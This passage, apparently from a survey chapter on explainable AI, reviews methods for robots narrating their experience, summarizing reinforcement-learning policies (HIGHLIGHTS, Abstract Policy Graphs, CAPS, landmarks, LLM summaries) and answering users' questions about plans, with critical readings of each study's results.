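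Each sentence received one of six labels, for a high or low setting on each of the three dimensions. The labels came from the survey questions. For example, an answer to the question of how to ask for a "briefer version" was labeled as a request for low specificity. The best classifier, based on the words in a sentence, chose the right label 73% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. It had little chance with some sentences, such as "How did you get here?", which contains nothing that points to any of the six labels.

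In a demonstration, a user first asks the robot "exactly" how it got there, and the classifier chooses a detailed narrative. The user then asks only about the open area, so the robot keeps the other settings and narrates just that part of the route. When the user asks it to rephrase this in terms of what it computed, the robot switches to coordinates. Each request changes one dimension of the narration. The classifier would still assign a single label to a sentence that asks for two changes, such as a brief account of the seventh floor only.

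Perera and colleagues then tested the system with seven people, who made 84 new requests. The researchers explained the three dimensions to the participants and told them which way to move the narration. After each request, the participants judged whether the new narration matched what they expected.

| Classifier's label | Matched | Almost matched | Did not match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 32 | 6 | 8 | 46 |
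| Incorrect | 8 | 6 | 24 | 38 |

Accuracy fell to 55%. One possible reason is that people in the online survey had borrowed words from the questions, such as "thoroughly" or "briefly", which would have made their sentences easier to classify. Perera and colleagues report a success rate of 64%, but this counts all 46 correct labels, including eight cases in which the user was not satisfied. Users judged that the new narration matched in 48% of cases and matched or almost matched in 62%.

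Some errors arose because, even after an explanation, it is easy to confuse how much the robot says with which part of the route it describes. One participant, whose task was to get a shorter description, wrote "Tell me about your whole path." The classifier labeled this as a request about locality, and the robot extended its account from the area near the elevator to the entire route. The participant said this was what they had expected.

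Perera and colleagues do not consider the errors a serious problem, because a user who gets the wrong narration can ask again. This is reasonable for a curious office worker with time to ask, but less so for someone who doesn't notice that the robot has left something out.

### Picking up a cup

In *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*, Zhu, Perera and colleagues extended verbalization to ARMAR-III, a humanoid robot that handles objects in a kitchen. A kitchen task involves movements of two hands as well as the base, rather than a single path through a building, so the robot logs its experience at different levels. One kind of entry records an action from the planner, such as grasping a cup. Others record short movements of the base or a hand, and the moments when a hand grasps or releases something.

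A new dimension, the semantic level, replaces locality and determines whether the robot narrates whole tasks, planned actions, or short movements. Abstraction and specificity apply only to the movements. The user can also restrict the narration to certain times and objects. Going from movements to planned actions resembles grouping steps into a compound task, which was not possible in the verbalization space for routes.

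At the level of planned actions, the robot reports "I picked up green cup on the sink with my right hand" and adds that this took four seconds. At the level of movements, a narration of another task includes "I moved my right hand from tableCenter to tableCorner1" and gives the distance as 44.345375 millimeters. The six decimal places are useless to almost anyone. The sentence is also misleading, because the two places are about 80 centimeters apart according to the coordinates in the robot's map, and the hand moved only about four.

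The error arises because the program replaces each end of a movement with the nearest landmark. If a hand crosses the midpoint between two landmarks, the program describes it as traveling all the way from one to the other, so the description can be wrong even when the coordinates and distance are correct.

The log can contain errors too. The program records a grasp whenever the robot's finger joints bend far enough in the closing direction, so it might report a grasp even if the hand closed on nothing, as the gearbox robot's gripper did when it missed its screw. Zhu and colleagues tested the system only in a simulation without such failures, and did not ask users to judge the narrations.

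Extending these systems also takes work, because a new building needs new labels and a new type of event needs a new template. Selvaraj concluded that labeling maps by hand would not scale, and trained a neural network to recognize from CoBot's camera images which floor the robot had reached by elevator. The network made no errors on the test images. It could supply one label that people would otherwise enter by hand, but the sentences still came from templates.

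### Letting a language model write the narration

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) replaced the templates with a language model in *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*. Their system, RONAR, narrates the experience of a one-armed mobile robot that does household tasks. The robot produces camera images, joint positions and messages from its task planner at different rates, and far more of them than anyone could read. RONAR turns them into text in three stages.

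The program adds up changes in the camera image and in the robot's joints, and marks a key event when the total passes a threshold or when the planner moves to a new state. For each key event, it writes three summaries: which objects are nearby and where, what the robot's parts are doing, and where the robot is in its plan. The plan summary includes the outcomes of earlier subgoals, so that the system can connect a failure to an earlier problem.

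In the third stage, the language model writes the narration. If *s*ₜ is the summary of the current event, *N*ₜ₋₁ the list of all earlier narrations and *m* the mode, the new narration is

*n*ₜ = LLM(*N*ₜ₋₁, *s*ₜ | *m*).

The model receives the earlier narrations so that it can continue smoothly and avoid repeating itself. The user chooses among three modes.

| Mode | What the narration contains |
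|---|---|
| Alert | Only information that needs the user's attention |
| Info | A few sentences on what the robot observes, does and plans, without numbers or names of parts |
| Debug | All the details, including numbers and technical names |

A mode is easier to choose than a point in a three-dimensional space, but each mode fixes several choices at once, so a technician who wants exact numbers about only the gripper has no suitable mode. Alert mode also relies on the language model to select the events that need attention. The model might classify the parcel robot's recharging as routine and omit it, even though that is the event that puzzles the receptionist.

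One message can also combine levels. *CoRI* generates spoken messages for robots that assist people physically, for example with bathing. In one, the robot says it is moving the towel from the person's left wrist to the left elbow with increasing pressure, and asks the person to hold still. The message contains the purpose of the motion, a detail of how it will feel and an instruction. Compared with a baseline, *CoRI* made a statistically significant difference to how clearly the robot communicated.

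### How well RONAR's narrations worked

Wang and colleagues recorded 70 runs of four household tasks, such as putting a dirty cup in the sink. They report 76 failures, although their breakdown by task adds up to 73. Experts labeled when and why each failure happened and how to recover from it.

The program misses some of these failures when it selects key events. Using only changes in the planner's state, it kept about 12 of the roughly 1,018 frames in an average run and captured 57% of the failures. When it also used the camera and joints, it kept about 251 frames at the most sensitive setting that still discarded any, and captured 74%. The planner's record of outcomes may still reveal a failure that the selected frames miss, but the language model does not receive the frames from when it happened.

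In automatic tests with the language model GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues compared RONAR's summaries with other ways of analyzing failures. RONAR was about 11% better at explaining failures and at recognizing risks in advance than REFLECT, an earlier system that summarizes a robot's experience. The two were about equally good at finding when a failure happened. RONAR was also 11% better at explaining failures than the same language model given all the raw data, and 29% better than a model given the raw data with images. With only camera images, RONAR was 50% worse at locating failures and 19% worse at explaining them.

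These comparisons suggest that a language model explains a robot's experience better when an earlier step has put the data into words. *A Graph-to-Text Approach to Knowledge-Grounded Response Generation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports a similar result for questions about what a robot has seen. A language model could not make good use of the observations' probabilities when it received them as structured data, but it could express how likely an observation was when it received the same data as sentences. To produce those sentences, someone has to decide which probabilities count as "likely" or "certain", and the final answer does not show that choice.

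Twenty-four people took part in the user studies. In the first, they rated narrations from five systems on a five-point scale. RONAR scored 4.50 overall, slightly above the language model with raw data at 4.13, while REFLECT scored 2.81. The ratings covered naturalness, informativeness, coherence and overall quality, so a fluent narration of events that never happened could score well on most of them.

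In the second study, participants examined four failures from the cup task and wrote down when each happened and why. They worked with a video, a video with all the sensor data, selected frames without narration, or selected frames with RONAR's narration. The narrated frames gave the best results overall. Participants using them were similar in accuracy to those using the plain video but needed significantly less time. Adding all the sensor data to the video did not make participants more accurate.

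Wang and colleagues describe this as more efficient failure recovery, but participants only located and explained the failures. They did not have to get the robot working again. Someone who knows that the gripper missed the cup still has to decide whether to move the cup, the arm or the whole robot. All the data also came from one robot in one home, and the two rounds of summarizing made the system slow and expensive to run. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do better.

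### What a template can guarantee

Every value in a template comes from a known place in the log or the map. A developer can check every template in advance, and anyone who doubts a sentence can look up the numbers behind it. Errors are therefore easy to trace, though a sentence can still be false, as the four-centimeter trip across the kitchen table shows. Once the developer corrects the rule for choosing landmarks, that mistake will not happen again.

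A robot that narrates from templates can describe only what its designers anticipated. CoBot's templates cover rooms, corridors, elevators, distances and times, so if a crowd blocked the corridor, the robot could report how long it spent there but couldn't mention the crowd. RONAR's language model doesn't need a predefined list of things to report. It can mention a chair in the way because the chair appears in the summary of the scene.

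With that freedom, the language model may add a detail that was not in the summary or leave out an important one, so someone has to check the text. Because each narration becomes part of the input for the next, an early mistake can also affect later narrations. A program could check a debug mode narration by comparing its numbers and part names with the log, but info mode deliberately omits both. Info mode suits newcomers, so the narrations that are hardest to check automatically go to the readers least able to notice an error.

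### What happened and why

Selvaraj separates describing an action from explaining it. "I reached here via the Fifth Avenue" is a description, and adding "because it was the shortest path" makes it an explanation. The templates for CoBot's routes produce only descriptions. One of the users Rosenthal and colleagues had in mind was an office worker who wants to know why the robot is late, but none of the 36 settings provides the reason. A detailed narrative with times could show that the robot spent several minutes in one corridor, but not what caused the delay.

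Marquart (2016), in *Complex AI Systems Explain Their Actions*, describes the CoBot team's aim as revealing the robots' choices and "hopefully the rationale" behind them. More detail alone will not reveal the rationale. If the parcel robot reports that it recharged for ten minutes and then took the lift, the receptionist may guess that it needed the charge for the lift. She would be right, but the same report would fit a robot that recharged because the lift was busy. The precondition that distinguishes these cases is in the planning model, not in the record of the trip.

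RONAR's language model infers reasons for failures from the events, the plan and general knowledge. Wang and colleagues could score these reasons because experts had labeled the causes. The inferred reason for a physical failure, such as a missed grasp, can be checked against the video. But if the robot explains why it chose one route over another, the explanation can be checked only by comparing the two plans, because the video doesn't show the rejected route.

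## Summarizing the behavior of reinforcement learning agents

A narration covers what a robot has already done. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent also needs to know what it would do in situations it has not yet faced. This is especially hard to predict for a reinforcement learning agent, which tries out actions, receives rewards, and gradually learns a policy that earns more of them. The policy is often a neural network that outputs an action for any state. It contains no plan or named tasks, so there is no ready-made coarser level at which to explain the agent's behavior.

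Policy summarization constructs a level of abstraction for explaining an agent's behavior. Some methods select a few examples of the behavior, and others group similar states and show how the agent moves between the groups. A model simplified to answer one question can leave out everything else, but a policy summary has to help with questions the user has not asked yet.

### Selecting the moments when the choice matters most

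Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compare their method to the videos that sports scouts make of a player's best moments. The program runs the agent in simulation and keeps short clips of situations in which the choice of action makes a large difference. To find them, it uses the agent's action values. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. The importance of a state is the gap between the best and worst actions:

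*I*(*s*) = max*ₐ* *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min*ₐ* *Q*(*s*, *a*).

Amir and Amir tested the method on Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. A larger dot, the power pellet, lets the player eat the ghosts for a short time. The values below are invented for illustration.

| State | Values of the three possible moves | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
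| Empty corridor | 300, 295, 290 | 10 | 5 |
| Next to a power pellet | 380, 330, 310 | 70 | 50 |
| Ghost on one side | 310, 300, 40 | 270 | 10 |

If the summary has room for only one clip, it will show the ghost. In the experiments, the program simulated 50 games and kept five clips of 40 steps each, including ten steps after the important state. Whenever it found a state more important than the least important one in the summary, it replaced that state's clip with a clip of the new state.

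The most important states often resemble each other. Suppose there is room for two clips, and Pac-Man meets a second ghost in a state with an importance of 250. Both clips will then show ghosts, and the viewer will not see the power pellet. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state only with the most similar state in the summary. If the summary contains the first ghost and the pellet, the second ghost is compared with the first, which is more important, so the pellet stays. But the result depends on the order of events. If both ghosts appear before the pellet, they fill the summary, and the pellet is not important enough to replace either of them.

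The last column of the table shows a different measure, which *I Don't Think So* (2021) adopts from work by Huber and colleagues and which makes the pellet the most important state. Next to the ghost, two of the three moves are almost equally good, and the gap between the best and worst moves is large only because the third leads into the ghost. Amir and Amir acknowledge this weakness of their formula, noting that when there are many possible actions, the worst may be one the agent would never consider.

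### Can viewers pick the better agent?

Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and the agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. In the first experiment, 40 people saw summaries of two agents side by side, without the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice. Each summary contained five clips, which were either selected by HIGHLIGHTS, selected at random or taken from the start of the agent's play.

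Participants' odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only for the agents with 400 and 2,000 games of training. The first clips were especially misleading for the pair that should have been easiest to tell apart. The best agent seemed to take more risks early, and participants expected it to lose.

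The second experiment, with 48 people, tested the more diverse summaries. For the two weakest agents, which were the hardest pair to compare, diversity raised the odds of a correct choice by a factor of 4.2. It made no significant difference for the other pairs. Many participants said they based their choice on one clip in which a ghost caught the weaker agent. They chose correctly because of it, but a single capture is poor evidence of how often an agent gets caught.

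Participants' confidence did not always match their accuracy. In the first experiment, they compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS summaries than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short summary is sufficient because they do not know what it leaves out.

These experiments tested whether people could judge which agent was better, but not whether they could predict what either agent would do. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) combined summaries with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the agent's action. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that the saliency maps did not explain single actions well. It instead combines summaries with reward decomposition, which shows which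 part of the agent's goal an action serves.

### When striking moments mislead

A summary can give a false impression of an agent's ordinary behavior even if every clip in it is accurate. If Pac-Man is next to a ghost in 2% of its steps, five clips of narrow escapes show how it handles ghosts but not how well it clears the maze the rest of the time. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is, so that they do not give single events too much or too little weight. Randomly chosen clips reflect these frequencies better but can easily miss a rare situation that matters.

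Selecting by the gap in values also hides some failures. When ghosts trap Pac-Man from both sides, every move has a low value, so the gap is small and the state counts as unimportant. The viewer will see the trap only if it occurs close to a state that counts as important. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the largest gaps identify moments typical of an agent's best performance. It adds other criteria for selecting clips to show the agent's limitations as well as its capabilities.

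The values are also the agent's own estimates. An agent that has not learned that ghosts are dangerous will assign similar values to moving toward one and moving away, so the summary may omit its worst mistake. The summary may also include decisions that need no explanation. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that in a small version of Pac-Man, the formula picked out states right next to food, where moving away would be a much worse choice than eating.

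*I Don't Think So* helps users compare two agents by selecting situations in which the agents would act differently. Like HIGHLIGHTS, it needs a list of separate actions, which a robot that can turn its wheels to any angle does not have. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) proposes a measure of divergence between two robots' behavior that does not require such a list.

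### Grouping states into a graph

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) summarizes an agent's whole policy in an Abstract Policy Graph. Each node is a group of states in which the agent takes the same action and expects a similar amount of future reward. Each edge gives the probability that the agent will next move to another group or stay in the same one.

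The program builds the graph from recorded steps of the agent, each with a state, an action and the state that followed:

1. It discards steps in which the current policy would choose a different action.
2. It groups the remaining states by action.
3. In each group, it measures how strongly each feature, a yes-or-no fact about the state, affects the state's value, which is the total future reward the agent expects from there.
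4. It splits a group in two by the feature with the strongest effect, and repeats this until no effect exceeds a threshold ε.
5. It sets the probability of each edge to the share of steps from one group that end in the other.

The importance of feature *f* in group *c* is the size of

*I_f*(*c*) = (*q*₀ − *q*₁) √(*p*₀*p*₁).

Here *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the average values of the states in which the feature is false and true, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the shares of such states in the group.

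### How merging states creates false predictions

Suppose a robot has learned to reach the bottom right cell of a small grid. A wall separates the two rows except for a ramp on the right. Moving east takes one minute and the ramp takes four. The table shows the robot's action in each cell and the minutes left until it reaches the goal.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | East (6) | East (5) | Down the ramp (4) |
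| Bottom row | East (2) | East (1) | Goal |

If the agent loses one unit of reward per minute, the value of a cell is minus the number of minutes left. Grouping by action puts the four "east" cells together. Their average value is −5.5 in the top row and −1.5 in the bottom row, and each row contains half the cells, so the importance of the row is 4 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 2. The same calculation for the column gives 0.5. With a threshold of 1, the program separates the rows and then stops. It would not split the group with a threshold above 2, and it would give every cell its own node with a threshold below 0.5.

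To predict several steps ahead, Topin and Veloso assume that the next group depends only on the current group. The predictions below also assume that the program has recorded one step from each cell.

| Nodes, not counting the goal | Robot at top left ever uses the ramp | Robot at top left uses the ramp as its second action | Robot at bottom left ever uses the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
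| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The smallest graph gives a robot in the bottom row an even chance of using a ramp that it never uses. The graph with three nodes corrects this but still gets the timing wrong, because a robot that has just started along the top row is in the same node as one about to reach the ramp. The graph with five nodes is correct, but it is no simpler than the grid.

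All three graphs show the right action for every cell, so each would get a perfect score on a test that only compares the agent's current action with the graph.

The formula also makes it easy to merge rare situations with common ones. Topin and Veloso interpret importance as the expected change in value when a feature switches from false to true, but the formula multiplies that change by √(*p*₀*p*₁), which is never more than one half. With a threshold of 1, two equally common kinds of state can differ by 2 in average value without being split. If one kind makes up only 1% of the group, they can differ by about 10. An Abstract Policy Graph may therefore group rare but important situations with ordinary behavior, whereas HIGHLIGHTS tends to show too many of them.

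Topin and Veloso tested their method on a simulated production task in which making one item may require others. A typical node contained every state in which the agent had items 2 and 3, and the agent's action in those states was to make item 1. Item 1 requires items 2 and 3, so an operator could check that the agent was using the requirements correctly. In tasks with 15 items and no randomness, the graphs predicted future actions consistently well. When chance determined which items the agent used up, accuracy fell steadily as the graphs predicted further ahead. The number of possible states ranged from 32 to more than a billion, but the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. The paper does not include a user study.

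### Labeled graphs of adjustable size

McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022), in *CAPS*, let the user choose how detailed the graph should be. Their program arranges up to 500 recorded steps in a tree of clusters. Each level of the tree gives a different graph, with fewer and broader nodes toward the top. By default, the program chooses the level with the lowest total of three quantities:

- the error in the values that the graph implies for its nodes
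- the average uncertainty about which action the agent takes within a node
- the number of nodes, multiplied by a penalty *α*

A higher *α* gives a smaller and less accurate graph. Someone has to choose *α*, because the formula does not determine how much accuracy a user should give up for simplicity. As printed, the first quantity omits the reward for the current step, so it can indicate an error even for a graph with one node per state.

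The program labels the nodes with phrases that the user supplies, such as "moving right quickly". It gives a node a phrase if the phrase applies to a large enough share of the node's states. An earlier method required phrases to apply to every state, and often found none that did. The looser rule produces more labels, but a label may be false for some of the states it covers.

In the user study, 120 people saw a picture from Mountain Car, a task in which a car has to climb out of a valley. The engine is too weak for the car to drive straight up, so it must first gain speed by rolling back and forth. Participants identified the node that matched the picture. The researchers then told them the correct node and asked what the car would do next.

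| Graph | Answers | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's abstract reports 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best method, but these figures cover only the 20 people in each group who took longest to answer. The full results still strongly favor CAPS. But the other two graphs had no verbal labels, so it is unclear from the study whether CAPS groups states better or just names them. Participants also learned the correct node before the second question, so they could read the action from the graph without understanding why the car behaves as it does.

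McCalmon and colleagues measured accuracy separately, as the share of the agent's actions that match the graph. CAPS scored at least as high as the other two methods in every task except a grid-world, where Topin and Veloso's method could memorize the agent's action in each state. A high score does not guarantee that the graph's longer predictions are right, as the example of the robot on the ramp shows.

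### Listing a policy's subgoals

*TLdR* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2020) summarizes a policy by its landmarks, the facts that become true in every successful run of that policy. For example, a traveler with a complicated policy for getting to the airport may only want to know the main stops: a station, the airport shuttle, the airport and the gate, in that order, and then the plane. Taking a taxi could be a landmark of one policy even if other policies reach the plane without a taxi. A traveler who wants more detail can select two landmarks, and the program will look for others between them.

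These summaries can be very short. In one set of test problems, policies that covered an average of 3,973 states had about six landmarks. But by definition, landmarks leave out whatever happens only in some runs. The traveler learns that the route includes the shuttle, but not what to do if it is late. In tasks with almost no uncertainty, every step of the route becomes a landmark, so the summary includes too much. The method also needs a planning model and a list of the states the policy can reach, and these may not exist for an agent with a neural network.

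To test whether people would choose landmarks themselves, Sreedharan and colleagues showed participants a policy for travel or package delivery and asked them to select four of 13 facts for a summary. Landmarks made up 76% of the facts selected by the 41 participants who remained after the study excluded those who failed questions about the policy. Random choices would have produced 38% to 46%, since five or six of the 13 facts were landmarks. The study did not test whether a list of landmarks helps people predict what the agent will do.

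*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests two-level graphs. The upper level shows how the agent moves between subtasks, and the lower level shows how it carries them out. Such a graph could show a traveler both the main stops on a trip and what to do if the shuttle is late.

### Summaries written by a language model

A later survey with the same main title, by Saulières (2026), reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024. It lists 13 works that summarize a policy through sequences of behavior and nine that approximate it with a graph. Its main examples of the two approaches are still HIGHLIGHTS and Abstract Policy Graphs. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) replaces the selected clips with a written summary.

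The SySLLM system turns each of an agent's observations and actions into a sentence. A language model then summarizes the agent's general behavior from the sentences of many runs. The model described one agent with a narrow field of view as following the wall on its right until it met an obstacle. Someone watching clips would have to infer this pattern, and a graph would show it only if its nodes happened to separate the relevant states.

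Experts watched two minutes of video of each agent and wrote their own summaries to compare with SySLLM's. On average, SySLLM's summaries covered 84% of the experts' points, and the experts supported 84% of SySLLM's points, with partial matches counting as half. Every expert rejected SySLLM's statement that one agent frequently checked for walls.

Experts can approve of a description that is misleading. SySLLM summarized the behavior of an agent that chose all its actions at random in Crafter, a game about gathering resources and making tools. The summary lists "Predictable Behavior" among the agent's traits, though only its poor performance is predictable, and attributes its repeated failures to a lack of learning from past mistakes. Experts still gave this summary the highest score of all for correctness.

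In the user study, 192 people compared SySLLM's text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos of agents that had to find a key and unlock a door. About 75% preferred the text, and some liked that it explained why the agent acted as it did, but the language model had access only to the agent's behavior, so any reasons it gave were inferences. Participants then had to match a text or video summary to one of three short videos of different agents. They did better than guessing with both kinds of summary, with no significant difference between the two. For the agent with the narrow field of view, people who read the text were significantly more confident (p = 0.0008) but not significantly more accurate.

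The study used GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old, so current models may write more accurate summaries. But the study provides no evidence that written summaries help people recognize an agent better than the clips from 2018 do, and participants did not have to predict what an agent would do in a new situation.

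## Letting the user ask for more or less detail

In most of the methods described so far, the system or its designer chooses the level of detail. Users can also choose it themselves, as CoBot's users did when they asked for a longer or shorter account of a route. Questions about a plan are harder to answer, because "why not do it this way?" may require the planner to find a new plan.

### Turning a question into a new plan

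Krarup and colleagues treat explanation as a repeated exchange. The user looks at a plan and asks a contrastive question. The program turns the foil, the alternative the user asked about, into a constraint, adds it to the planning model and runs the same planner again. The user then compares the two plans and can ask another question. The user can keep adding constraints or return to any earlier version of the problem and try something else.

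The constraints cover the types of questions that people asked in the study with 15 participants, none of whom worked in planning. They watched animations of a family crossing a river, trucks and planes delivering packages, and a robot arranging objects on a grid, and replayed each one until they had no more questions. Of the 168 questions they asked, 151 fit one of seven types. The table combines the three types that concern timing.

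| Question | Number | Constraint on the new plan |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this action in the plan? | 75 | Leave the action out |
| Why this action here rather than that one? | 35 | Keep the plan up to this point, then take the other action |
| Why is this action not in the plan? | 17 | Include the action |
| Why are these two actions in this order? | 10 | Reverse the order |
| Why does this action happen at this time? | 14 | Restrict the action to another period |

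In the paper's main example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move two pallets. Pallet 1 goes to shelf 6, and pallet 2 goes from shelf 6 to shelf 1. The planner has Tom prepare the shelves and Jerry carry both pallets, which takes 20 minutes. Tom passes shelf 6 early on, so the user asks why Tom doesn't load pallet 2 there. The program changes the model in three steps:

1. It adds the fact "Tom has loaded pallet 2 at shelf 6", which is false at the start.
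2. It makes this fact an effect of Tom loading pallet 2 at shelf 6.
3. It adds the fact to the goal.

A plan can now reach the goal only if Tom loads the pallet. The planner finds one that takes 23.5 minutes, so the user learns that the suggestion adds three and a half minutes. The plan takes longer because Jerry waits near shelf 6 for 11 minutes. Tom has to come back there, and the shelf has room for only one robot. The user has to compare two lists of 13 timed actions to discover this. The user can choose what each answer is about, but every answer consists of primitive actions.

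The planner can also satisfy a constraint with an action that serves no purpose. If the user asks why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4, the new plan has Tom prepare it and then continue as before, although no pallet ever goes there. Krarup and colleagues intend to develop constraints that make the suggested action contribute to the goal.

The method is often fast enough for a conversation. Krarup and colleagues tested 840 randomly generated questions on 12 problems, and the median extra planning time was under four seconds for every problem. For 86 questions, the planner found no plan within its time limit of three or six minutes. Some constraints led to a better plan than the original, because the planner does not always find the best one, so a user who doubts a plan may be right.

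In a second study, 20 volunteers used the tool to understand the warehouse plan. Half saw the two plans with the differences and costs highlighted, and half saw them side by side without highlighting. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. The reported p-value of about 0.0000001 fits a test that treated every rating as if it came from a different person, so it overstates the certainty.

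Both groups could ask as many questions as they liked, so the study tested the effect of the highlighting, not of asking questions. It also measured satisfaction rather than understanding. Some participants commented that they wanted the logic behind a decision, or an answer "in the format of a sentence".

### Putting facts in a helpful order

A system can also limit how much the user has to absorb at once. *Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Amy, who suggests a trip to an outlet mall. Her friend Monica replies that the car is ready, then that the rain will stop soon, and finally that the shops are closed for a holiday. Amy would have preferred to hear about the holiday first.

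The method starts with the facts that model reconciliation would tell the user, and looks for the order that takes the least effort to follow. Each fact changes the user's model from *M* to *M*′. The method estimates the effort of this step as a weighted sum,

*ρ*(*M*, *M*′) = Σ*ᵢ* *θᵢ* *ψᵢ*(*M*, *M*′).

Some of the features *ψᵢ* measure how much the user's expected plan changes, for example by counting the actions that differ. Others are specific to the task. The program learns the weights *θᵢ* through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's preferences from their choices. Here the choices are the orders in which people explained things to someone else, and the program looks for the weights that make those orders most probable.

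The paper defines the best order as the one with the lowest total *ρ*, but its learning formula gives a higher probability to orders with a higher total, so one of the two needs a minus sign. Measures of plan change alone cannot explain Amy's annoyance, because in the paper's model her plan changes exactly once, when she hears about the holiday, whatever the order.

In the first experiment, participants guided someone out of an office building after an earthquake by reporting fires, blocked doors and other changes one at a time. After learning from 66 responses, the program predicted the order of the reports in 23 of 27 new responses. A second experiment tested whether the learned order helps listeners, who had to find a safe route through a damaged nuclear plant after hearing which places were dangerous.

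| Order of the facts | People with the correct route | Workload (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 26 of 27 | 41.9 |
| Random | 41 of 48 | 52.5 |
| By distance from the start | 8 of 12 | 58.4 |

The difference in workload was statistically significant, but the difference in correct routes between the learned and random orders could easily be due to chance. The researchers used only 87 of 163 responses, leaving out people who took more than four minutes or failed a check question. If a confusing order made people slow, the four-minute cutoff would have removed some of its worst results.

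### Explaining while the robot works

In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) have the robot give facts gradually as it carries out the plan. The program computes the plan that the user expects and finds the first action that differs from the robot's plan. Just before that action, the robot tells the user the fewest facts needed to make the two plans agree up to that point. The program then repeats this with the user's updated model.

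If the robot holds back a fact, revealing it later may make an earlier action look wrong. The strictest version of the method delays only facts that cannot do this. Checking this is slow, so in practice the program prepares all the parts of the explanation before the robot starts and revises them if they conflict. A second version only makes the next action understandable, assuming that busy people do not reconsider past actions. In a third, the robot's actions only have to match one of the plans that the user would consider equally good.

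In an experiment, participants supervised a simulated Mars rover while solving spatial puzzles. They did not know at first that the rover had limited storage or had to calibrate its camera. They judged whether each of 30 actions was questionable, including two random actions that the researchers had inserted.

| How people received the explanation | Accuracy | Actions questioned |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, before the start | 80.4% | 7.3 |
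| In parts, at evenly spaced times | 74.6% | 8.8 |
| In parts that explain the plan so far | 85.8% | 5.3 |
| In parts that explain the next action | 85.2% | 5.3 |
| In parts that allow any equally good plan | 87.2% | 4.9 |

The three online methods did significantly better than the other two and reduced workload. Dividing the explanation without regard to the plan was worse than giving it all at once, so the benefit seems to come from hearing a fact when it becomes relevant.

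Zakershahrak and colleagues interpret the smaller number of questioned actions as greater trust. But because they kept only the 94 of 150 participants who had identified both random actions, the results show fewer false alarms, not whether online explanations make supervisors more likely to miss a real error. Online explanations also do not suit someone who has to approve a plan before it starts, because some of the reasons are given only after that.

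### Learning from objections

All of these methods for timing and ordering facts need a model of what the user knows. Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, do without one and let the user argue with the system. An argument is a consistent set of statements that implies a claim, with no statement to spare. The dialogue has four kinds of move:

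- Query: the user asks for an argument for a claim.
- Support: the system gives one.
- Refute: either side gives an argument that contradicts an earlier one.
- Understand: either side has nothing to add.

The dialogue ends when the user has no more questions or objections. The user needs to understand the system's reasons but does not have to agree with them.

Suppose the receptionist and the parcel robot follow these rules. She remembers that the battery was at 80% this morning and that the robot once rode the lift at 45%.

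| The receptionist's move | The robot's response | What her move reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Query: why does the robot have to recharge? | Riding up requires a battery above 50%, and the battery is below that | She lacks a relevant fact, has one wrong, or has not combined them |
| Refute: the battery is at 80% | It is at 41% now | Her information about the charge is out of date |
| Query: why does riding up require 50%? | It repeats the requirement | She does not know the reason for the threshold |
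| Refute: the robot rode up at 45% last week | Understand | She may know something that the planning model lacks |
| Understand | None | She has no further move, but may still disagree |

The receptionist's first question leaves several possibilities open, and her objection narrows them down. The third answer is unhelpful because the technician entered the threshold without a reason, and the paper's definition allows a statement to be an argument for itself. The robot cannot give more detail than its model contains, however much she asks for. Her last objection could help the technician correct the threshold, but the robot only acknowledges it.

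Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every such dialogue ends and is "successful", meaning that the user's beliefs would imply the disputed claim if the user accepted the system's arguments. Because the proof assumes this acceptance, it cannot show that a real person has understood the arguments. Simulated dialogues could also be long, taking up to 556 moves with the largest sets of statements.

In a user study, 97 people tried to find out why a cleaning robot was offline. After the same opening question, 49 received a single explanation based on what they had read about the robot, and 48 could choose from four follow-up questions. On a four-question multiple-choice test, the single-explanation group averaged 0.30 correct answers and the follow-up group averaged 2.60.

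Random guessing would produce an average of 1.0, because each question had four options. The single explanation must have omitted facts needed for the test or led people to wrong answers. The comparison therefore shows that people did better with access to more relevant information. Testing whether the dialogue itself helped would have required a third group that received the answers to all four questions as one text.

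### Planning together with the user

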